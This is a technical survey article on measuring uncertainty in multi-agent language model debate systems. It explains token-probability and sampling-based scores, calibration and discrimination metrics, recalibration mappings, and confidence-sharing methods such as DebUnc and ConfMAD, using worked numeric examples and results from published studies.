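# Measuring Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Language Model Systems, and the Limits of After-the-Fact Scores and Stated Confidence

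## Multi-agent language model systems and what an uncertainty score measures

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. An agent is such a model together with its instructions, a record of the conversation and, often, tools such as a search engine. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages before the system returns one result. In much of the research, the agents are copies of a single model that receive separate prompts (input texts).

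An uncertainty score is a number attached to a result and meant to be higher when the result is more likely to be wrong, while a confidence score is meant to be lower. Researchers have many such scores for one model answering one question. Scoring a system of several agents is harder because the final answer depends on what the agents told one another, and a score that works for one agent's reply may not work for the group's answer.

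### One debate, message by message

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the now-standard arrangement, in which several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers, and revise their own. Du and colleagues mainly used three agents and two rounds, because more of either requires more computation.

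The example below uses a question from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exam questions. The question, which *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces, asks what chronic obstruction of the urethra by an enlarged prostate does to kidney tissue. The options are hyperplasia (more cells), hypertrophy (larger cells), atrophy (wasting) and dysplasia (abnormal development), and the answer key gives atrophy as correct. The course of the debate is invented for illustration, but it uses Li and colleagues' prompts.

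In round 1, agents A, B and C each receive the question and an instruction to state the answer at the end. None of them receives the others' responses. Suppose A and C each write a paragraph about back-pressure thinning the kidney and answer "atrophy", while B writes that muscle thickens when it works against a blockage and answers "hypertrophy".

In round 2, each agent receives the full responses of the other two, a request to use them "carefully as additional advice" and give an updated answer, and then the question again. The agent's own first response is still in its record. B therefore receives two arguments for atrophy alongside its own for hypertrophy, while A and C each receive one argument for each answer. Suppose B changes its answer to atrophy.

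All three now answer atrophy, but the system still has to return one result. Li and colleagues put the three last responses into another prompt and ask a model to reason over them. Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024), in *DebUnc*, take a majority vote instead, and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) treats the set of last responses as the output. The wording of the prompts also varies. The template in *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), which covers professional medicine questions among others, places the agent's own latest opinion below those of its peers and includes an instruction to put the final answer in curly brackets.

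Li and colleagues describe a run as a directed graph. Every message is a node, and an arrow goes from a message to each later message whose writer had read it. With the agent's letter and the round's number as a label, the kidney debate looks like this:

```
question      →  A1   B1   C1
A1, B1, C1    →  A2
A1, B1, C1    →  B2
A1, B1, C1    →  C2
A2, B2, C2    →  final answer
```

Of the nine arrows between the rounds, six carry an agent's words to another agent and three carry an agent's words back to itself. The drawing omits the question, which goes into every call. There are seven messages, including the final answer, and a score computed on the final answer alone uses only one of them directly.

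Debate tends to raise accuracy, though not by much in newer tests. Using the 2023 version of ChatGPT, Du and colleagues raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 63.9% with a single agent to 71.1% with debate. Li and colleagues tested three rounds of debate on 200 MedMCQA questions. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 67.5% for GPT-4o mini and from 71% to 73%, or four questions, for Llama 4 Scout, but did not rise for Qwen 3.5-9B. In every case, more than a quarter of the debated answers were still wrong, so someone still has to identify which ones.

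Other arrangements change who reads what. In a proposer–critic system such as *Dialectic-Med* (2026), one agent defends a diagnosis, another looks for counter-evidence, and a mediator rules. In *BLUEmed* (2026), two medical experts argue for up to two rounds, and a judge decides from their arguments and the retrieved references without seeing the clinical note. In a pipeline, each agent completes one stage and passes its output to the next. Teams can also change during a run. DyLAN, the other system Li and colleagues tested, starts with several agents and uses a ranking step to drop the weaker ones. These differences matter for scoring. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes cooperative peers. A critic's confidence also has no clear meaning unless we know what it was criticising.

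### Where the uncertainty comes from

A model can get the kidney question wrong for several unrelated reasons. The question could be ambiguous. Without the word "kidney", for example, hypertrophy would be a defensible answer, since the bladder muscle does thicken in response to an obstruction. Or the model may lack the knowledge because its training data covered the topic rarely or in a muddled way.

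Random sampling is a separate source of uncertainty. A model draws each token at random, so it can write "atrophy" once and "hypertrophy" the next time from the same prompt. The temperature setting controls how much the draws vary, and Yoffe and colleagues set it to 1 so that their three copies of one model would give varied responses. Tools can also add uncertainty if the agents use them, because a search may return an outdated page or a database query may fail.

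Other agents' claims are a source of uncertainty found only in groups. When B adopts atrophy in round 2, its new answer rests partly on claims by A and C that it may not have checked. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) write in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent that accepts a confident claim inherits the uncertainty behind it, often without knowing where the claim came from. There is evidence that agents do little checking. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran an automated auditor over 14,400 medical cases and found that agents repeated initial views instead of re-examining the source evidence in 98.42% of them. This figure needs some care because a case counts if the fault appears anywhere in it, and because the auditor was somewhat stricter than the human experts who validated it.

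Lin and colleagues use a similar list but add errors that occur early and accumulate over later steps. Separating the sources of uncertainty is useful because each calls for a different response, and a single number cannot show which response is needed. Ambiguity calls for asking the user to clarify, missing knowledge for consulting a reference work or a human expert, a doubtful tool result for running a second query, and a doubtful consensus for examining the dissenting agents' answers.

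Statisticians formally separate noise from ignorance by considering many models that fit the training data and splitting the total uncertainty into two parts. The average uncertainty within each model measures noise, and the disagreement between models measures ignorance. Lin and colleagues point out that this method fails for a deployed language model because there is only one model, so the disagreement term is always zero and all the uncertainty is counted as noise. Running three copies of the model does not solve the problem, because they have the same parameters and their first answers differ only through random sampling.

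Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write the total for a whole run as a sum:

U(run) = U(question) + Σ [ U(action) + U(what comes back) ]

The sum covers every step of the run. Each action is conditional on everything before it, and "what comes back" means the replies from tools and users. For a single model giving a single reply, the sum reduces to U(question) + U(answer given the question). Oh and colleagues observe that most existing methods estimate only the last term. That term can be low even when the agent has misread the question.

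### Two ambiguous labels

Writers on this subject use "post-hoc" for two operations. One is scoring an existing output without changing how the system produced it. The other is recalibration, which corrects raw confidences with a mapping fitted on examples whose right answers are known. The simplest such mapping is temperature scaling, which is unrelated to the sampling temperature above and works on the odds. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If the fitted temperature is 2, the method takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%. A raw 80% becomes 67%, so the answers keep the same order.

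Post-hoc scoring can include more than the final answer. The method of Li and colleagues takes in every message of the run, but it calculates the score afterward, using only probabilities that the models had already produced.

"Prompt-based" is also ambiguous. It can mean asking a model, in a prompt, how sure it is. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) do this in part of their study, *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*. After each answer they ask the model to rate its certainty, and they average three such ratings. "Prompt-based" can also mean writing one agent's confidence into another agent's prompt. Yoffe and colleagues do this in one version of their system, but they compute the confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the models for it. They then convert it to a number from 1 to 10 for the other agents to read. A system can do both. In ReConcile,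 an earlier system that Yoffe and colleagues cite, agents report their own confidence and pass it on. An objection to models' self-knowledge therefore applies to ReConcile but not to the confidences that Yoffe and colleagues compute.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system's confidence has good calibration if it matches how often the system is right, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. It has good discrimination if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A system can have either property without the other.

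A system that answers seven out of ten questions correctly and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help find the three errors. Lin and colleagues make this point about any constant confidence. A second system with the same accuracy might report 99% on the seven right answers and 98% on the three wrong ones. A cutoff between the two numbers would catch every error, but the system is badly calibrated because the answers it gives 98% confidence are always wrong. Recalibration could fix the second system if the mapping were flexible enough to change 98% to zero. It can't make the first system's reports useful for finding errors, because any mapping turns a constant 70% into another constant.

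The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a system gives three right answers, with uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two wrong ones, with scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The 0.9 is higher than all three right answers' scores, and the 0.5 is higher than two of them. The wrong answer therefore has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is about 83%. A tied pair would count as half, and scores assigned at random would give about 50%.

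AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it also works for the many scores that are not probabilities. In one example from Li and colleagues, an agent gives the same correct answer in both rounds, but the log-probability of its response drops from −13.05 to −41.02, which they attribute to the second response being wordier. One can rank such numbers but cannot check them against a frequency. The example also shows that a score may partly measure length.

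The remaining measures are easiest to follow on the same five answers, with confidence taken as one minus uncertainty.

| Uncertainty | Confidence | Answer | Squared error | Accuracy if the system keeps this answer and those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | right | 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 70% | right | 0.09 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | wrong | 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 40% | right | 0.36 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10% | wrong | 0.01 | 60% |

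Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. With two bins split at 50%, the lower bin holds three answers with an average confidence of 33% and an accuracy of 33%, a gap of zero. The upper bin holds two answers with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 100%, a gap of 20 points. The ECE is two fifths of 20 points, or 8 points. With ten bins, each answer has its own bin, and the ECE of the same answers is 32 points. Using only five answers exaggerates the effect, but Lin and colleagues report that the choice of bins can also change which method scores better in real comparisons.

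The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and in this example the score is 0.72 divided by 5, or 0.144. Because it combines calibration and discrimination, it can hide poor performance on one of them. The constant 70% scores 0.21, which is better than the 99-and-98 system's score of about 0.29, although only the 99-and-98 system could help anyone find an error.

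The accuracy-rejection curve is closest to how people would use a score. It plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system discards the least confident ones. The last column of the table, read upwards, gives these accuracies as 60%, 75%, 67%, 100% and 100%. The dip to 67% comes from the one pair ranked in the wrong order. Elahi and colleagues use the area under this curve as their main measure. The area depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so a more accurate system can have a larger area even if its scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

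Oh and colleagues tested three standard uncertainty scores on tool-using agents in simulated retail and telecom service and got AUROCs between 47% and 69%.

There are four competing views on what to do about this. The view behind the most common practice is that a score computed on the final answer is enough. Yoffe and colleagues think that agents should learn how sure their peers are during the debate. Li and colleagues think the score has to cover the whole interaction. *Every Response Counts* (2026) also takes this view, and combines the uncertainty of single responses with that of the run. The most demanding view is that people should be able to trace uncertainty to its source, and that decision rules should have a proven bound on their error rates.

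## The case for scoring the final answer

The simplest way to judge the result of a debate is to ignore the debate and apply a score developed for single models to the final answer, as if one model had written it.

Scoring the final answer leaves the agents, their prompts and their messages unchanged. It also works with any arrangement of agents, because a debate, a pipeline and a proposer–critic pair all end in an answer. *Every Response Counts* applied one such score without changes to three different systems: a pair of agents that take turns, a team in which a central agent hands out tasks, and a system that chooses the next speaker at each turn. Some of the scores need only text, so an outside auditor could compute them too. People act on the final answer, so if an agent makes a mistake in round 1 and corrects it in round 2, the mistake does no harm, and a score that counts it may raise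 a false alarm.

These methods also have the longest record. Lin and colleagues call them mature and well benchmarked, though they think agents need more. In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) object that a score on a finished output comes too late to guide the system, but they also regard this work as foundational.

### Scores from token probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

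P(answer | input) = P(token 1 | input) × P(token 2 | input, token 1) × …

The usual uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of this product, so improbable answers get high scores. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%. The product is 36% and the score is −ln 0.36, or 1.02. Researchers call this score maximum sequence probability, although one can compute it for any answer, not only the most probable one.

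Each extra token makes the product smaller. An answer of six tokens with the same three probabilities twice over has a probability of 13% and a score of 2.04, although the model was just as sure of its tokens on average. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the number of tokens, L:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × ln P(answer | input))

Both answers have a perplexity of 1.41, which means the model's uncertainty at each step was roughly that of a choice among 1.41 equally likely tokens.

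These two scores require almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed the probabilities. Their main weakness is that each probability is for a specific wording rather than a meaning. "Atrophy" and "the tissue wastes away" are the same answer to the kidney question, but a model may give them very different probabilities.

### Scores from repeated sampling

Semantic entropy deals with this by asking the model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning, and computing the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the answers are spread across them. A second, smaller model usually does the grouping by judging whether one answer follows from another. Two answers go in the same group if each follows from the other.

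Suppose that seven of ten answers mean atrophy, two mean hypertrophy and one means dysplasia. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with one meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. This version just counts the answers, so it needs no access to token probabilities. Another version weights each answer by its probability.

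Sorting answers into groups is crude when they overlap in part. Graph measures keep the degrees of similarity instead. Each sampled answer is a node, and each pair of answers has a similarity between 0 and 1. With M samples, the degree score is

U = 1 − (sum of all similarities) / M²,

where the sum includes each answer's similarity to itself. For the ten answers above, with a similarity of 1 within groups and 0 between them, the sum is 49 + 4 + 1 = 54 and the score is 0.46. If the hypertrophy answers were half similar to the atrophy answers, the sum would rise to 68 and the score would fall to 0.32. The semantic entropy would still be 0.80, because the groups would be the same.

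A related score gives a soft count of the different meanings by adding up eigenvalues of a matrix built from the same similarities. In this example, the score is exactly 3 if every similarity is 0 or 1, and partial overlap makes it fractional.

Semantic entropy and the two graph scores have a common limitation. They measure how much the model varies on a question, so they give the same value whether the system returned one of the seven answers or the odd one out. CoCoA, a hybrid method from Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, scores the returned answer itself. It multiplies the answer's token-based uncertainty by its average dissimilarity to the samples:

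U = −ln P(answer | input) × average of (1 − similarity to each sample)

If the answer with a token score of 1.02 matches seven of the ten samples, its CoCoA score is 1.02 × 0.3, or 0.31. If it matches only one, the score is 1.02 × 0.9, or 0.92.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the two uncertainties is a heuristic choice, though it worked better than adding them in their tests. When all the samples match the answer, the second factor is zero, so the product is zero however low the answer's probability was. A model that makes the same mistake every time is therefore scored as fully certain. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, warn about such repeated mistakes and suggest taking the larger of the two uncertainties instead of their product for high-risk uses.

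### How well the scores work for single models

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, tested many uncertainty scores under the same conditions. Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio. It divides the improvement in quality from discarding the most uncertain answers first, rather than discarding at random, by the improvement from a perfect ranking. A score no better than chance gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

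The length of the answer mattered a great deal. These are their results for two open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, over question answering, translation and summarisation:

| Characters in the answer | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Degree score | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

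The score that takes the least compute did best on the shortest answers and fell behind as answers grew longer, while the degree score continued to do well. The type of task may partly explain this, since multiple-choice questions have very short answers and worked arithmetic has long ones.

Later work has improved on these methods, but more in some settings than in others. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the models always took the most probable next token, adding CoCoA's similarity term to sequence probability raised the rejection ratio on question answering by only 0.03 to 0.04, for example from 0.41 to 0.45 for Llama 3.1. On translation the gain was 0.11 to 0.15. When the models sampled several answers and returned the most probable one, the gains were larger, at 0.08 to 0.19 on question answering and 0.23 to 0.47 on translation.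 Many wordings of a translation are acceptable, which may explain why comparing meanings helps more there.

Hobelsberger and colleagues compared CoCoA with sequence probability and with the confidence the model states when asked. They tested a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on four question sets. The last two columns of the table show the effect of keeping only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 80%.

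| Questions | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, sequence probability | AUROC, CoCoA | Accuracy before and after filtering | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 65% | 67% | 69% | 79% → 91% | 33% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 57% | 84% | 84% | 89% → 96% | 72% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 70% | 84% | 84% | 61% → 87% | 53% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 55% | 84% | 79% | 68% → 89% | 39% |

These scores are useful. On the arithmetic questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% while it got 65% of the answers right, so its stated confidence was nearly worthless there, but its token probabilities ranked the answers well. The filtering results warrant more caution, because Hobelsberger and colleagues converted CoCoA to a percentage scale using the range of scores in the test set. The 80% cutoff therefore depended on the other questions in the test, whereas a system in use would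 have to fix the scale beforehand.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using factual, arithmetic and programming questions. The degree and eigenvalue scores did best overall. Performance also depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. The effect of reasoning matters for debates because their agents nearly always write out their reasoning.

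### Turning scores into confidences

None of the sampling scores is a probability of being right, and sequence probability is one only in a loose sense. Recalibration fills the gap. Besides temperature scaling, two other mappings are common, and all three are simplest to write with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a raw confidence p:

- Temperature scaling: new log-odds = old log-odds / T
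- Platt scaling: new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b
- Beta scaling: new log-odds = a × ln p − b × ln(1 − p) + c

Temperature scaling fits one number, which moves every confidence towards or away from 50%. It never moves 50% itself, so it can't correct a system that is right only a third of the time when its confidence is 50%. Platt scaling can, because it fits a second number that shifts all the log-odds up or down. It also accepts a raw score in place of the log-odds, so it can turn a log-probability such as −41 into a confidence. Beta scaling can adjust high and low confidences differently. It reduces to Platt scaling when a and b are equal, and to temperature scaling when c is also zero.

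The table shows one setting each of temperature scaling (temperature 2), Platt scaling (a = 1/2, with b chosen to halve the odds) and beta scaling (a = 1, b = 1/2, c = 0).

| Raw confidence | Temperature | Platt | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 41% |
| 90% | 75% | 60% | 74% |
| 99% | 91% | 83% | 91% |

This beta mapping adjusts high confidence scores almost the same way temperature scaling does, but it barely changes scores of 10%. It would suit a system that is overconfident at high scores and about right at low ones.

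When their slopes are positive, all three mappings keep the answers in the same order, so they leave AUROC unchanged. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues describe two more flexible mappings. One sorts the scores into bins and assigns each bin the average quality of its answers, which can change the order unpredictably. The other, isotonic regression, fits a curve of almost any shape that never reverses the order.

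### What the transcript does to the final answer

The numbers so far come from models given only a question. In the last round of a debate, an agent's input also includes the transcript of what the other agents wrote, so its token probabilities give P(answer | question, transcript) rather than P(answer | question).

Take agent B in the kidney debate, where atrophy is correct. The following probabilities are invented.

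| What B has read | Atrophy (right) | Hypertrophy (wrong) | Another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| The question and two replies for atrophy | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| The question and two replies for hypertrophy | 8% | 90% | 2% |

B gives the right answer with 92% probability when A and C argue for atrophy, and the wrong answer with 90% probability when they argue for hypertrophy. The uncertainty scores are 0.08 and 0.11, so the wrong answer looks almost as reliable as the right one. It may not matter whether C reached hypertrophy independently or copied it from A, because a language model predicts text from the preceding text, and an answer that already appears twice is a likely continuation.

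Sampling B's last reply again would not expose the problem. Ten new replies to the same prompt would split about nine to one in favour of hypertrophy, giving a semantic entropy of 0.33. Ten replies to the question alone would split five, four and one, giving an entropy of 0.94. The graph scores would also be lower with the full prompt, and CoCoA's score would be small because it is the product of two small numbers.

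If A and C had each found good evidence, B should become surer after reading it, but the final probability cannot distinguish this from mere repetition. The score depends on the transcript by definition, though invented numbers can't show how large the effect is. A direct test would hold the question fixed, vary only what the peers wrote, and measure the probability of the answer with and without new evidence in their replies. Indirect support comes from Li and colleagues' finding that standard scores can become less reliable on multi-agent output even as accuracy rises.

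### Earlier rounds and the price of repeating them

A final-answer score also leaves out how the agents reached the answer. In one run, three agents might all answer atrophy from the start. In another, they might start with three different answers, atrophy, hypertrophy and dysplasia, but all answer atrophy in the last round. The two answers could easily get the same score, but a person with time to check only one run might well choose the second.

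When a system answers by majority vote, no model writes the final answer, so that answer has no token probabilities to score. An evaluator has to score one agent's last reply or average over several, and the choice can change the result.

Defenders of scoring the final answer can fairly reply that more text does not mean more information. *Every Response Counts* computed the eigenvalue score both from the final answers and from all the messages. Including all the messages lowered the AUROC in 22 of the 27 combinations of three multi-agent systems, three models and three sets of questions. This is evidence against applying a score designed for answers to whole conversations. It doesn't rule out scores designed for conversations, and the same tests favoured one of those.

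Sampling the whole debate repeatedly would recover some of the lost history, but it requires many model calls. A debate with three agents and three rounds takes 9 calls, so five samples take 45, and the later calls are long because their prompts contain the other agents' replies. Li and colleagues consider this prohibitive. If a judge writes the final answer, one can repeat only the judge's call, so five samples add just four calls. But all five judgements rest on the same transcript, so they show only how much the judge varies, not how differently the debate might have gone.

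Running the whole system several times doesn't guarantee a good score either. *Every Response Counts* ran each system ten times per question. The eigenvalue score on the ten final answers had an AUROC between 52% and 71%, and it was below 60% in 20 of the 27 combinations. Each run had its own transcript, so a shared transcript can't explain these results. A more likely explanation, which Hobelsberger and colleagues warn of, is that a system that makes the same mistake in every run looks consistent. The figures are not directly comparable with those for single models above, because the models and most of the tasks differ and because GPT-5 decided which answers were correct. They are still poor results for methods recommended mainly on their past performance.

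### How far the replies go

Part of the trouble with final-answer scores comes from long answers, and defenders of these scores can avoid it by scoring a condensed answer, such as an option letter. Sequence probability did best on answers of one or two characters, and a letter can't get a worse score for being wordy. Condensing the answer does little to reduce the transcript's influence, since the letter still comes after everything the agents wrote, including the answering agent's own reasoning. If a separate call condenses a long reply to one word, the word's probability will mostly reflect how easy it was to copy.

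A defender could go further and compute the probability of the condensed answer from the question alone. That takes one extra call and removes the peers' influence, but it also removes any benefit of the debate. If B initially gave atrophy a low probability and then changed its answer because of a sound argument, the score would still be low because it is computed without that argument.

A better answer to the objection about computation is to use scores that need only one pass, which are not always worse than those that need repeated sampling. In the question-answering tests by Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, sequence probability beat semantic entropy for all three models when they always took the most probable next token. Semantic entropy did better, though only barely for Llama 3.1, when the models returned the most probable of several sampled answers. A more refined single-pass score,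 claim-conditioned probability, checks whether the other tokens the model might have written at each step would have changed the meaning. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues found it among the best methods for question answering. Single-pass scores answer the objection as long as the model's provider reveals token probabilities. Otherwise, the main alternative is repeated sampling, which again requires the 45 calls.

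The best reply is to recalibrate on the system's own outputs. This means running the complete debate on questions with known answers, recording the final score each time, and fitting the mapping to those results. If debate inflates confidence, so that answers with a raw 90% are right only 70% of the time, the fitted mapping will turn 90% into 70%. This works without knowing why debate inflates confidence. It takes many model calls, but mostly before the system goes into use. With 1,000 labelled questions, the number that Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues set aside from each dataset, the nine-call debate needs 9,000 calls. Changing the model, prompt or number of rounds can change the relation between score and accuracy, and the 9,000 calls must then be repeated.

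Recalibration can't distinguish between two runs with nearly the same raw score. In the invented example, B's right answer had a score of 92% and its wrong answer 90%. A smooth mapping might lower both to about 70%, which would be accurate on average but wouldn't help a user decide which answer to check. The information that distinguishes them is in the transcript, and the mapping uses only the final score.

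## The case for agents telling one another how sure they are

A score on the final answer comes too late to change what the agents concluded. In the second view, each agent tells the others how confident it is while they can still revise their answers.

A listener should give "I'm fairly sure it's atrophy" more weight than "atrophy, at a guess", even though the answer is the same. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people made better joint decisions when they could communicate their uncertainty. People convey much of that uncertainty through tone of voice and facial expression, but agents exchange only text, and language models tend to write with the same assurance whether they are right or wrong. An agent in a plain debate can therefore read its peers' conclusions but has little to help it judge which peers to trust.

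A simple calculation shows how much this information could help. Suppose that in the kidney debate A and C each have 55% confidence in hypertrophy, while B has 90% confidence in atrophy. Suppose also that these are the only two options, that the confidences are well calibrated and that the agents err independently. B's confidence gives odds of 9 to 1 for atrophy. A and C each contribute odds of 1.22 to 1 for hypertrophy, or 1.49 to 1 together. The combined odds are about 6 to 1 for atrophy, a probability of 86%, but a majority vote would choose hypertrophy. The calculation requires accurate confidences, independent errors and a listener that weighs the numbers properly, and it is doubtful whether language models provide any of these.

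### DebUnc: confidence from token probabilities

DebUnc, a system by Yoffe and colleagues, has three copies of one model debate for three rounds and then vote. Unlike ordinary debate, it computes an uncertainty for every reply after each round and passes both on in the next round.

The main measure is mean token entropy. It uses the same formula as semantic entropy, but applies it to the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens instead of the shares of different answers. A token has an entropy of 0.33 if the model splits its probability 90–10 between two candidates, and 0.69 if the split is 50–50. The system averages these values over the whole reply, including the reasoning, so uncertainty about wording counts as much as uncertainty about the answer. Yoffe and colleagues also tried TokenSAR, which averages the tokens' negative log-probabilities and gives more weight to the tokens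 that matter most to the meaning. Finding those weights requires a second model, which made the debates about 50% slower.

A system can tell agents how uncertain their peers are by writing it into the prompt. In an example from Yoffe and colleagues, three agents compute 17 + 16 × 3 + 24 and answer 69.8, 89 and 65, with uncertainties of 0.295, 0.146 and 0.314. The right answer is 89. The system inverts the uncertainties to get about 3.4, 6.8 and 3.2, rescales these to average 5, then rounds them and keeps them between 1 and 10. The resulting confidences are 4, 7 and 4. Each agent then reads its peers' replies with these numbers beside them.

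The other way is to adjust the model's attention, without showing any agent a number. To produce a token, a model gives every earlier token an attention weight, which sets how much that earlier token influences the new one. DebUnc multiplies the weights on each agent's latest reply by the inverse of that agent's uncertainty, then rescales them so that the replies' combined weight stays the same. If the three arithmetic replies started with equal shares of attention, they would end up with 25%, 51% and 24%. One variant shifts attention only among the peers' replies, and another includes the agent's own.

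Both channels carry only relative confidence. Three agents with equal entropies each get a 5, whether they are all guessing or all nearly certain. An agent can learn which peer is more confident, but not whether any of them has good reason to be.

Yoffe and colleagues tested the system on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using MMLU, school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, and random arithmetic. They drew 100 questions from each set and ran every version five times. They also added an oracle, which sets confidence using the answer key. It gives right replies a 10 and wrong ones a 1 in the prompt, and multiplies the weights on wrong replies by 0.00001 in the attention channel. The oracle is unusable in practice, but it shows how much each channel could achieve with a perfect signal.

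| Confidence | How agents receive it | Accuracy, Mistral 7B | Accuracy, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 63% |
| Token entropy | Prompt | 54% | 63% |
| Token entropy | Attention, peers only | 54% | 63% |
| Token entropy | Attention, all replies | 55% | 64% |
| Oracle | Prompt | 57% | 67% |
| Oracle | Attention, peers only | 64% | 73% |
| Oracle | Attention, all replies | 67% | 72% |

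With a real measure, the gain is at most two points, and the margins of error are one to two points. These margins reflect only variation between runs on the same 100 questions, so they understate the uncertainty about other questions. TokenSAR did no better than entropy.

The gain is so small partly because entropy is a weak signal, with an average AUROC of only 63%, and partly because the prompt is a poor way to convey confidence. In the oracle rows, where the numbers beside the replies were perfect, accuracy still rose by only four points for each model. The fairest comparison is with the variant that shifts attention only among peers, because agents in the prompt version also receive only their peers' confidences. Using the same perfect information to shift attention raised accuracy by seven more points for Mistral and six more for Llama than putting it in the prompt did. Agents in the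 prompt version often failed to use the information they were given.

Yoffe and colleagues take these results as a sign that debates will improve as uncertainty measures do. Their trend lines support this. A ten-point rise in AUROC went with a relative accuracy gain of about 6% when confidence was conveyed through attention over all replies, and under 2% when it was conveyed through the prompt. But the oracle's AUROC is 100% by construction and the real measures averaged about 62%, so the lines depend heavily on two distant groups of points. The oracle also reveals which answers are wrong, which even a well-calibrated agent can't tell among the answers it is 70% sure of. Some of the 14 points that Mistral gained with the oracle are therefore unattainable for any measure that doesn't have access to the correct answers.

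Attention scaling has practical limits too. It requires access to the model's code, so it can't be used with most commercial models. It also acts only while the agent writes its new reply, so when the model first processes the prompt, a low-confidence reply near the top can still influence how the model represents a high-confidence reply further down.

### ConfMAD: putting different models on one scale

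Entropies are comparable between copies of one model, but when the agents are different models, 80% confidence from one may mean less than 70% from another. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, address this problem with ConfMAD. They paired GPT-4o mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. The two models first answered separately, then took turns for two rounds, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every reply. Lin and Hooi prompted them to pay special attention to these scores and to examine low-confidence answers more closely.

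ConfMAD can obtain an agent's confidence in two ways. It can ask the model for a number, or it can calculate one from the token probabilities of the final answer, excluding the reasoning before it. The calculated confidence is the inverse of the answer's perplexity, so a perplexity of 1.41 becomes 71%.

Before the debates, Lin and Hooi fitted recalibration mappings on separate questions, using only first-round answers. They compared Platt scaling, temperature scaling (for token probabilities only) and histogram binning (the mapping by bins), and found Platt scaling the most reliable. The table shows its results on hard arithmetic (BIGGSM), mixed reasoning tasks (BBH), MMLU and competition mathematics (MATH).

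| GPT-4o mini with | Questions | Better model alone | Debate without confidence | Token confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | BIGGSM | 62.8% | 62.1% | 63.2% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BBH | 71.8% | 73.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU | 82.0% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | 60.0% | 69.3% | 71.1% | 72.5% |
| Phi-4 | BIGGSM | 76.0% | 69.3% | 74.7% | 73.0% |
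| Phi-4 | BBH | 71.8% | 73.8% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Phi-4 | MMLU | 78.2% | 80.5% | 83.5% | 83.4% |
| Phi-4 | MATH | 73.0% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 78.4% |

Debate with confidence beat debate without it in every row. Part of the gain comes from how the system picks its answer. ConfMAD returns the more confident agent's answer, while the plain debate takes a majority vote, which with two agents means a random choice whenever they disagree. But the agents evidently also got better at revising their answers. With recalibrated token confidence, each model's own last answer became more accurate on every set of questions, by 0.8 to 7.8 points.

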